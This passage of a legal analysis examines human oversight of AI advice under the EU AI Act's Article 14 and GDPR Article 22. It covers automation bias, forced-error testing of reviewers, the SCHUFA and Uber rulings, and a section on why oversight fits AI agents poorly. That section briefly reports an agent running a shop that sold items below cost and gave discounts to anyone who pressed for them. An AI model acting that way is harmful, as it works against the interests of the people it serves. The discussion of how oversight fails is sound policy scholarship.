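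The proportionality clauses weaken the argument less than they seem to. They let a provider choose lighter measures where the risks are small, and a provider could reasonably argue that making every credit decision fully checkable is disproportionate. But because the measures must be commensurate with the risk, they must also become heavier as the stakes rise. The technical feasibility qualification applies only to measures built into the system, so a provider who cannot build in a useful check must still identify measures for the deployer to take. Article 14(1), which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, contains none of these qualifications.

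A better objection is that the overseer may not need to judge individual pieces of advice, because Article 14 requires people to oversee the *system*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches performance over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. It adds a compliance layer, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A bank's risk team might notice that defaults among approved borrowers had risen from 5% to 9% and suspend the scoring system. That would prevent a good deal of harm, even though the loan officers could not have spotted the rise from their own files. On this view, published accuracy figures and competent monitoring could be enough.

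Whether that satisfies the Act depends on what kind of law one takes the Act to be. Laux and Ruschemeier describe it as a merger of two approaches that do not fit together well. Product-safety law measures harm against a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental-rights law is meant to give each person the greatest possible protection. A stable error rate of 5% may be acceptable under product-safety law, but it does not protect an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused when the officer reviewing the file could not have noticed the error.

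Article 14 therefore probably does not prohibit advice merely because the recipient cannot judge it case by case. The argument for a prohibition is stronger when nobody can assess the system's output across many cases either. Credit advice is easy to assess this way because lenders eventually learn whether most loans are repaid. Advice to judges is much harder to assess because no later event shows which judgments were correct. If the judges also could not assess the system's reasoning, the provider could offer little except a way to ignore the system or switch it off, and it is hard to see how that could count as effective oversight.

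### Three readings of effective oversight

Behind this dispute are three different ideas of what a provider and deployer have to achieve.

| Reading | What the bank must show | Can uncheckable advice comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Working override | Officers can reject any recommendation and stop the system | Yes |
| Capable overseer | The people it assigns can recognise errors well enough to act on them | Only if someone can detect errors across many cases |
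| Proven reduction in errors | Oversight measurably reduces harmful mistakes | Only if oversight of the system as a whole does so |

A working override is not enough to satisfy the Act, which also requires understanding, interpretation and a competent overseer. The reading that an override is enough is easy to apply, because an inspector can press the button and see whether it works. AESIA's guide gives this reading some support by treating the powers to override and interrupt as the ones that determine the level of human oversight. Baum and Laux would presumably reject it, since they refuse to call it oversight when a person clicks "approve" without real judgement.

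The capable-overseer reading fits the whole text better. It explains why a provider has to enable people to understand the system and why a deployer has to choose those people with some care. AESIA also leans this way when it discusses automation bias. It says that people who use the system must know the underlying business process well, because they have to evaluate the output and make the final decision. The weakness of this reading is that an overseer who can detect some errors may still make the results worse, like the overseer in the earlier example who overrode the system at every disagreement.

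Requiring a proven reduction in errors would deal with this problem. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person intervenes on errors and leaves good outputs alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. Even a handover requires more than a working override, because the person must understand the situation well enough to take control safely.

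Reading Article 14 as requiring a proven reduction in errors seems too strong. The article states what oversight must *aim* to do and what people must be *enabled* to do, but it does not require a particular result. The same overseer can also improve a fairly accurate system and make a more accurate one worse, so under this reading a bank could comply with a mediocre system and fall out of compliance by buying a better one. Counting harm instead of errors reduces this problem, because averting a single catastrophe may justify many unnecessary overrides, but somebody must then put a value on each kind of mistake.

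The capable-overseer reading is probably closest to what the legislators wrote. No court has chosen between the readings, because the rules do not apply yet.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The provision was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. The European Parliament, citing experiments, had warned in an opinion that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but that explanation is not in the final preamble.

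Article 14 places a modest duty on providers, who must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and put a paragraph about the bias in the manual. They reject that interpretation because nobody would then examine whether the measure works, and they argue that the provider remains responsible for whether overseers become aware of the bias.

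Even real awareness would do little to help an officer who cannot check the advice. A warning may make her more suspicious, but she will then reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. If the warning raised the number of random overrides in the earlier example from 125 to 200, the bank's loss would grow from about 19 correct results to 30.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry about this kind of overcorrection. A provider might comply by making its system display warnings that its output may be wrong, to encourage the overseer to disagree. The deployer and the people whose cases went wrong would bear the consequences of the resulting mistakes, not the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to the machine. This position is coherent, but an applicant for disability benefit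 may not care whether a person or a computer made the mistake.

Article 14 also puts the duty of awareness on the provider alone, even though the deployer has much more influence over many of the causes of automation bias. Research links the bias to the design of the interface and the way it presents information, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, training, workload, the complexity of the task, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The duty falls on the provider because the Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, which is mainly concerned with whoever supplies the product. Laux and Ruschemeier think a similar duty for deployers can plausibly be read into Article 26(2), at least for the causes they control. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a bank would probably contest this.

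A breach would be difficult to prove on either side. One bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, since a careful person may also follow bad advice. An investigator would normally need to examine many decisions or re-enact the process as an experiment, which takes time and money. There is no standard test for automation bias. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for example by reading the information that overseers received and checking the time stamps on their decisions. Forty approvals in ten minutes would suggest poor oversight, even if nobody knew which approvals were wrong.

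The hardest problem is the lack of a right answer. Showing that someone relied too much on a system requires knowing how much reliance would have been justified. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system whose provider treats selection as unfair if any group's success rate falls below 80% of the best group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure, although inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. The employer may look at the candidates and conclude that the selection was fair. A court might reach yet another conclusion, because EU discrimination law has traditionally relied less on such statistics and more on context and judicial intuition. If the overseer lets the list stand, it is therefore unclear whether automation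 bias has occurred.

Article 14 becomes harder to enforce as AI advice becomes harder to check, because it is harder to prove that an overseer accepted advice too readily when no one can tell whether the advice was right.

### Two people for biometric identification

The Act does require people to check individual outputs in remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera system reports that a visitor to a stadium is on a list of banned fans, two reviewers must each confirm the match before staff turn the visitor away.

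The rule makes sense here because people can usually do something to check a match, such as comparing the two faces. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 81% of true matches but only 4% of false ones. The deployer then misses more of the people it is looking for than it would with one reviewer, but stops far fewer innocent visitors.

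But the two reviewers' mistakes often won't be independent. The same blurred image or strong resemblance may mislead both, and in the worst case the second reviewer adds nothing. Requiring them to work "separately" should stop one from adopting the other's conclusion, but it does not give them different evidence. Each may also assume that the other is being careful. Gaube and colleagues documented this kind of risk in a hiring process with two designated overseers, where it could become unclear who was responsible.

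Adding a second reviewer also does not help when neither reviewer can check the advice. If two people each confirm 70% of matches regardless of whether they are true, together they confirm 49% of the true matches and 49% of the false ones. The deployer then acts on fewer matches, but the same share of them are true.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where separate verification is not required if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

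### How to test for compliance

To enforce Article 14, an authority would need a way to tell good oversight from bad. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches at opposite ends of a range. With a checklist, an auditor checks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and has received training, and whether there is a stop button. With empirical testing, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

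Checklists are easy to complete, but a bank could tick every box even if its officers could not judge the advice. Empirical tests measure that ability directly, but they require expertise in psychology, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests as staff leave and providers update their systems. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using an empirical test when the checklist does not give a clear result. But useless oversight can still get a clear result on the checklist, in which case no test would follow.

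They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue after an audit has begun that its own form of oversight was the best available.

AESIA proposes a test called a forced error mode. The provider builds in a function that makes deliberate mistakes, for use only in test environments. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and as part of staff training. In one of the agency's examples, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it.

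A simple version of the test can take about a working day, at ten minutes a file. Suppose a bank gives an officer 40 old files and plants an error in 20 of the recommendations. She rejects 12 of the bad recommendations and 2 of the good ones. Someone who rejected 14 files at random would do at least this well only about once in 900 attempts, so she almost certainly has some ability to tell bad recommendations from good ones.

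The test must include good recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Even so, the result may overstate how well she catches errors in her normal work. She knows she is taking a test, half the recommendations are wrong instead of one in twenty, and somebody had to recognise each error to plant it. An amount that plainly conflicts with a family's income is easier to catch than a subtle flaw in how a model weighs employment history. When nobody knows the right answer, an examiner can still plant crude mistakes, but passing would be little evidence that the officer can catch the mistakes that matter most.

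Gaube and colleagues offer a way to diagnose why oversight fails. They divide monitoring into three conditions: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A loan officer might never learn that an applicant has changed jobs, overlook the fact on page 30 of a file, or read it without realising that the model used the old salary. Each failure needs a different remedy. For intervention, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether a suitable action is feasible in the circumstances.

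Their framework includes a template for documenting all this, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Filling it in exposed unclear roles and hidden dependencies, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors. An organisation could fill in the template thoroughly and discover that its overseers have no basis for judging the system's output. That would be valuable to know, although Gaube and colleagues leave open what regulators should do when meaningful oversight is unachievable.

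System logs are weaker evidence than they may seem. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a consultant's technical report without experimental results, Janssen (2026) points out that a bare log may record what the system did and when, but not whether a person had the authority and enough time to intervene. Even a log that included both would only help to show that a person could override the system, not that they were capable of overseeing it.

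Technical standards should eventually make the duty more concrete. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to it. The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and it was open for public comment until 7 October.

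The contents list that DIN published covers most of the subjects in dispute. It includes clauses on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, awareness of automation bias and, separately, testing for it. It also covers the interpretation of outputs, retrospective review, continuous monitoring, and the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. For biometric identification, it includes the independence and competency of reviewers. How much these clauses will require depends on their wording. For example, a duty to test for automation bias would demand much more if it required trials with the people who will do the job than if it let a provider test a few of its own employees once.

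The European Commission also planned to issue guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as knowledge improves. The standards would then cover other biases too, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. They proposed changing the standards rather than the Act because they thought an amendment unlikely. The Act was amended in 2026, sooner than they expected, but the amendment did not include their idea.

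### AI agents

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 14 fits AI agents particularly badly. Agents pursue a goal through a long series of actions, with little or only occasional human involvement. They argue that Article 14(4) presupposes that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and that someone can stop or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for an overseer to follow. An automatic stop mechanism works only if somebody has anticipated the dangerous event, and reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has sent money or deleted records.

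Their main example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suitable suppliers and responded to employees' requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and the shop lost money. A person reviewing the transactions one at a time might have approved many of them, because the problem was the pattern across transactions.

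The critique applies only partly to systems that advise. Refusing a recommendation is usually simple, and there may be nothing to reverse. But the system's behaviour is still hard to follow, and may be even harder. An agent might spend an hour consulting databases, comparing documents and passing work to other agents before recommending that a bank refuse a loan. The loan officer could override that recommendation immediately, but she might need a week to check the hundreds of steps behind it.

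Agents also make the line between advising and acting less clear. An agent preparing a recommendation may contact the applicant's employer or request a credit report, and the officer cannot undo those steps by rejecting the recommendation. AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. For an agent, this would mean approving every query and message, which would remove most of the reason for using one.

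Many companies build their agents on another firm's general-purpose model. Article 14 requires these companies to help overseers interpret outputs and understand limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's disclosure rules for model providers are not detailed enough to make this possible. The company that sells the loan agent may then be unable to explain a recommendation to the bank, however good its interface is.

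## When advice counts as an automated decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. It has applied since May 2018, while the AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily enough. Advice can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision, if people follow it closely enough, whether or not they could have checked it.

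### A prohibition with three exceptions

The idea is older than the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from resting an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 22(1) of the GDPR now gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

- it is a decision about them;
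- it is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling";
- it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or contracts, for example by refusing a social benefit. One example of a decision covered by Article 22, given in the GDPR's preamble, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

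Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may make a decision covered by Article 22 if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data), if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

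Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision counts as solely automated and one of the article's exceptions allows the decision.

| Situation | Result under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| A person's involvement counts, and no automated score determines the outcome | The article does not apply and gives no right to human intervention |
| The decision is solely automated and no exception applies | The decision is unlawful |
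| The decision is solely automated, and a contract requires it or the person consents | Allowed, if the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision |
| The decision is solely automated and a law authorises it | Allowed, if that law provides suitable safeguards, which the Court reads as including the same rights |

An applicant may therefore have more rights against an openly automated refusal than against one that a bank officer has looked over. If the officer's involvement means that the decision was not based solely on automated processing, Article 22 does not entitle the applicant to ask for another person to review it.

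The controller must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties explain much of what happened in the SCHUFA case.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. To estimate this, it assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reproduces the Court's judgment with an introduction.

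A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

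OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court had found as a fact that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient. It had also noticed that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

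In its first judgment on Article 22, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically produces a score about someone's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with them. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would create a risk of circumventing the article. An agency and a bank could divide the work between them, and the applicant would lose the protection of Article 22.

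SCHUFA's scores could still be lawful if a German statute on scoring authorised them. The Court left that question to the Wiesbaden judges, who had serious doubts, partly because the statute regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them. If the statute were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be breaching Article 22.

### Why the score can be the decision

According to Noguera, companies generally believed before this ruling that they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. In OQ's case, a bank employee did so. If the Court had asked only whether the bank's refusal was solely automated, the employee's involvement might have been enough to keep the refusal outside the article.

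The Court instead applied the three conditions to the score:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The score is solely automated, since SCHUFA produces it by automated profiling.
3. It affects the applicant significantly, because the bank draws strongly on it and nearly always refuses when it is too low.

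The bank employee can affect only the last of these points, by giving the score less weight. She cannot make the score any less automated, because SCHUFA has finished calculating it before she sees it.

This brings the law close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. The bank has the formal right to decide, but the Court looked at what played "a determining role" in the outcome. The Court did not settle whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision. It said only that, even if it were, the bank would generally be unable to give the applicant the information she was entitled to.

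### Advice that people follow without checking

The "draws strongly" test is considerably easier to apply than Article 14 of the AI Act when nobody can check the advice. An investigator can't show that an overseer misses errors without knowing which recommendations were wrong. But the investigator can start to show that a bank draws strongly on a score by counting how many low-scoring applicants it refused. The bank should have those figures, and the count doesn't require knowing who would have repaid.

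But the figures don't show whether officers rely on the score or independently agree with it. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. Officers at one bank have ten minutes per file and simply follow the score. Officers at the other assess every file carefully and nearly always reach the same conclusion as the score. It seems wrong to say that the careful officers draw strongly on the score, since they would have refused almost the same people without it. The Court did not have to address this problem, because the Wiesbaden judges had found that the score normally determined what the lender did.

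A court that had to determine how much the score influences officers could ask for an experiment in which they decide a sample of files without seeing it. If they still refuse 96% of the low-scoring applicants, the score has little effect, but if they refuse only 55%, it is probably causing many of the refusals.

The test also covers advice that officers could check but don't. This seems right, because an applicant is no better off if the officer who copied a bad score could have questioned it. But advice that officers can't check may fall outside the test if they often ignore it. In the earlier example, the system was right 95% of the time and the overseer 80%. If the overseer ignored 400 of 1,000 recommendations at random and decided those cases herself, it would be harder to argue that the bank drew strongly on the system. The bank would also get 60 fewer cases right. Few banks would do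 this on purpose, but a compliance department that set its officers a target for overrides might have a similar effect.

When Article 22 does apply, it does not require the bank to find an officer who can evaluate the score, but some of its safeguards may still help. The Court said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These improve the score, which may be more useful than a reviewer who cannot judge it. The applicant, who has a right to express a view, could also point out a fact that the model has missed, such as a new job. Lange gives such missed facts as one ground for not deferring to a system.

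### Following the advice 60% of the time

The Court did not set a minimum percentage. "Almost all cases" was how the Wiesbaden court described what banks did, and the Court did not rule out a lower rate. Still, a lender that follows the advice it receives 60% of the time has a good argument that it is outside the rule. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, infer that producing a score is not covered if lenders give significant weight to other factors.

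An overall rate of 60% can be misleading, though. Suppose two banks use a system that recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants and approving the other 800.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals that officers follow | 120 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Recommended approvals that officers follow | 480 of 800 | 410 of 800 |
| All recommendations that officers follow | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |

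Bank B refuses 95% of the applicants the system recommends refusing, and its officers use their own judgement mainly on those the system would approve. Since the Court looked at what happened to applicants with an insufficient score, the advice at Bank B probably counts as an automated decision despite the bank's overall rate of 60%, while the advice at Bank A probably doesn't.

There is also an argument for examining each decision separately. Article 22 protects individuals, and an applicant whose officer at Bank A simply copied the recommendation is no better off because another officer often ignores recommendations. The judgment's phrase "almost all cases" suggests that the test is the lender's general practice, but it does not clearly exclude this narrower approach. Copying would be hard to prove in an individual case, because the bank's totals do not show which officers did it.

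### When one organisation advises and decides

Many banks build their own scoring models. The Court's ruling is about a credit agency and a third party, and its warning about circumvention refers to a situation with "three stakeholders". Boardman and Lölfing suggest there may be room to treat cases differently where they do not create the same gap in protection. A bank that runs its own model can presumably find out how the model works and explain it to the applicant.

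But a bank that can explain a score may not have to. The GDPR's specific duty to provide information about the logic involved is tied to automated decisions, so if the officer's signature takes the refusal outside Article 22, that duty does not require the bank to explain the score. The Court also based its conclusion first on the wording of Article 22, and used the gap in protection to support it. Its reading of the word "decision" does not depend on there being two companies, and it would be strange if a bank could avoid the rule by moving its scoring in-house.

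A court might not need the SCHUFA reasoning in such a case. It could instead ask whether the officer's part in the refusal was meaningful enough to count as human involvement. If it was not, the bank's own decision would be solely automated.

### When the advice is not about an individual

Article 22 protects data subjects, meaning the identifiable people the data relate to. A company is not a data subject, so the bank officer's advice on a corporate loan is normally outside the article, as it is outside the AI Act's high-risk list. Article 22 may still apply to sole traders, because their business data are often personal data under the GDPR.

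The minister's strategy for a dispute with another country is outside Article 22 even if the minister follows the system's advice every time. The advice might not use any personal data. Even if it uses a profile of the other side's chief negotiator, for example, the strategy is not a decision about that negotiator with legal or similarly significant effects. Thousands of people might lose their jobs because of the strategy, but it would still not be a decision about any of them in particular. The current plans to reform the GDPR seem unlikely to change this, because the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

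The GDPR very likely does not cover the commander's system, even though a strike recommendation can have extremely severe effects on identifiable people. The regulation excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example.

### Criticism and later cases

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that whether a score is a decision now depends on what someone else does with it. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. This is awkward for the agency, which has to inform people before it processes their data. It may not yet know how the score will be used, or by whom, since employers and insurers use credit scores too.

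One solution Genicot considers is to treat every credit score as a decision. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores. A rule covering every score would be much easier to apply, but it would also extend Article 22 to scores that make hardly any difference. The AI Act instead avoids the uncertainty by classifying systems according to their intended purpose.

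Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, question the ruling's factual premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically forbid lenders to base a decision solely on the score. This objection is not very strong, since the Wiesbaden court made a finding about what lenders did, not what they had agreed to do. But it is a fair warning against assuming that other lenders behave the same way.

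They also think it is an overstatement to say that the ruling affects all providers of predictive AI, though they accept that it could cover others who supply critical support for decisions. Noguera expects it to influence health care, insurance, housing and employment. Both views fit the test, which depends on how people use a particular system.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. Rijo reports that the Court requires controllers to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A controller that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court. It cannot simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied this guidance and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information. These rulings make it easier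 for an applicant to find a wrong entry in her data, but they do not clarify how much someone must rely on a score before it counts as a decision.

The largest recent penalty does not clarify how strongly a person must rely on a recommendation before it counts as an automated decision either. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes how Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data-protection authority (DPA) found that these decisions were fully automated, so it did not need to ask how strongly a person had relied on a recommendation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned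 events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus package. The package's AI part became Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The GDPR changes are in a separate bill that is not yet law, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

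The Commission wanted to present Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. Member states seem to have resisted this. In March, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The preamble in the Council of the EU's June draft of its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again described a right not to be subject to such decisions.

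That draft also addressed the exception for contracts. To use it, a bank must show that an automated decision is necessary for the loan contract. An applicant might object that it isn't necessary if an officer could decide instead. Under the draft preamble, the fact that a human could also make the decision would not prevent the bank from automating it.

This would make it easier to automate decisions, but would not necessarily leave the applicant worse off. A bank would have less reason to employ an officer who approves whatever the system recommends, and if it automated the decision openly, the applicant would gain the right to human intervention. The change could also help credit agencies. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so Boardman and Lölfing think one could argue that an agency's score is necessary for the contract between the lender and the applicant. The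 draft preamble's explanation of Article 22 does not cover how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after their ambassadors discussed an earlier compromise but did not adopt it, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after the Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the bill. A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded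 in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Since February 2026, it has generally allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data.

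## What a human reviewer must do for the review to count

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can try to avoid it by having a person review the system's recommendation on each applicant. Regulators and courts have had to work out how much human involvement is enough. They have focused on the reviewer's powers and conduct, and have mostly left open whether the reviewer must be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

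### Before the decision and after it

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person properly considers it before it takes effect, but not if a person reviews it only after someone complains. In the second case, the decision is still automated, and the review is only one of the safeguards that make it lawful.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data-protection authority, advised that public bodies may automatically select cases for scrutiny without a specific statute. They must first deal with the risk of discrimination, and a person must then meaningfully assess the selected cases.

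The main guidance on both kinds of review is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often called WP251. The Working Party was the group of EU data-protection authorities that preceded the EDPB. Under the guidelines, someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision" should consider all the relevant data before the decision is made. Someone who reviews the decision afterwards needs similar powers and must assess the data thoroughly, including anything the applicant adds.

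Review on request can be useful even when the officer cannot judge the system's advice. Suppose a system refuses 200 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. An officer who decided all 200 cases afresh, with 80% accuracy, would get 160 right, compared with the system's 180. But if half of the wrongly refused applicants and a tenth of the others ask for a review, she sees only 28 cases. The system got 18 of these right, and she would get about 22 right. She does better on these cases because wrongly refused applicants are more likely to ask for a review. This depends on applicants having some idea of when a refusal is wrong. It also assumes that the officer is as accurate on contested cases as on others, which may be optimistic.

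### What makes a review meaningful

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's profiles without any actual influence on the result. The guidelines expressly require the reviewer to have authority, competence and information, and they imply that the reviewer also needs enough time and must actually consider the case.

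A reviewer's authority to make a decision has little to do with her ability to judge the system's output. A loan officer can have full power to grant a loan without knowing whether the score she is given is sound.

Competence is more promising, but it is unclear what the reviewer must be competent at. The guidelines refer to competence to change the decision, which for a bank officer most naturally means knowing how to make a lending decision. An officer with twenty years' experience has that competence even if she cannot say when the model is likely to fail. One could reasonably argue that competently changing a decision requires knowing when it needs changing, but the guidelines do not say so explicitly.

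The reviewer's information matters because it may include facts that the system lacks. The Dutch authority's final guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Reading the whole file won't help the reviewer much if the system has already taken everything in it into account.

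The Working Party does not set a minimum review time, but nobody can thoroughly assess a sixty-page file in two minutes. More time helps only when the reviewer is able to check the advice but needs longer to do it.

Actual consideration is the hardest part to define. If the test is influence on the result, an officer who rejects three in ten recommendations at random passes, while one who studies every file and always agrees seems to fail. The Working Party presumably did not intend either result. In its example, a person reviews a recommendation and "takes account of other factors" in making the final decision. The example describes how the reviewer reasons, which she could do even if she were bad at spotting errors.

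So a reviewer can probably satisfy all these requirements and still be unable to evaluate the advice. The best counter-argument is that such a review defeats the purpose of the rule. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the draft of the Dutch guidance, takes from the AI Act the idea that human involvement protects people against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions. A reviewer who catches no errors doesn't provide that protection. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports a related objection from some respondents to the draft, who described certain algorithms as virtually impossible to follow and so not transparent enough for reviewers.

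The Dutch draft also suggested ways to check whether a review is real, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. An organisation could monitor how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. It could also plant misleading data or false outputs to see whether reviewers notice, much as in AESIA's forced error mode. The second test is better because a rejection rate doesn't show whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. The authority adds that an organisation must not shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. That seems right, since a reviewer who fails the test may have had an impossible job.

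### What Uber's reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, the court examined what Uber's reviewers had done before the company deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that this had persuaded the court of first instance that the human intervention was meaningful.

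The Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to drivers after a temporary block and based its decisions on those conversations. Uber also failed to explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.

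The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had actually intervened.

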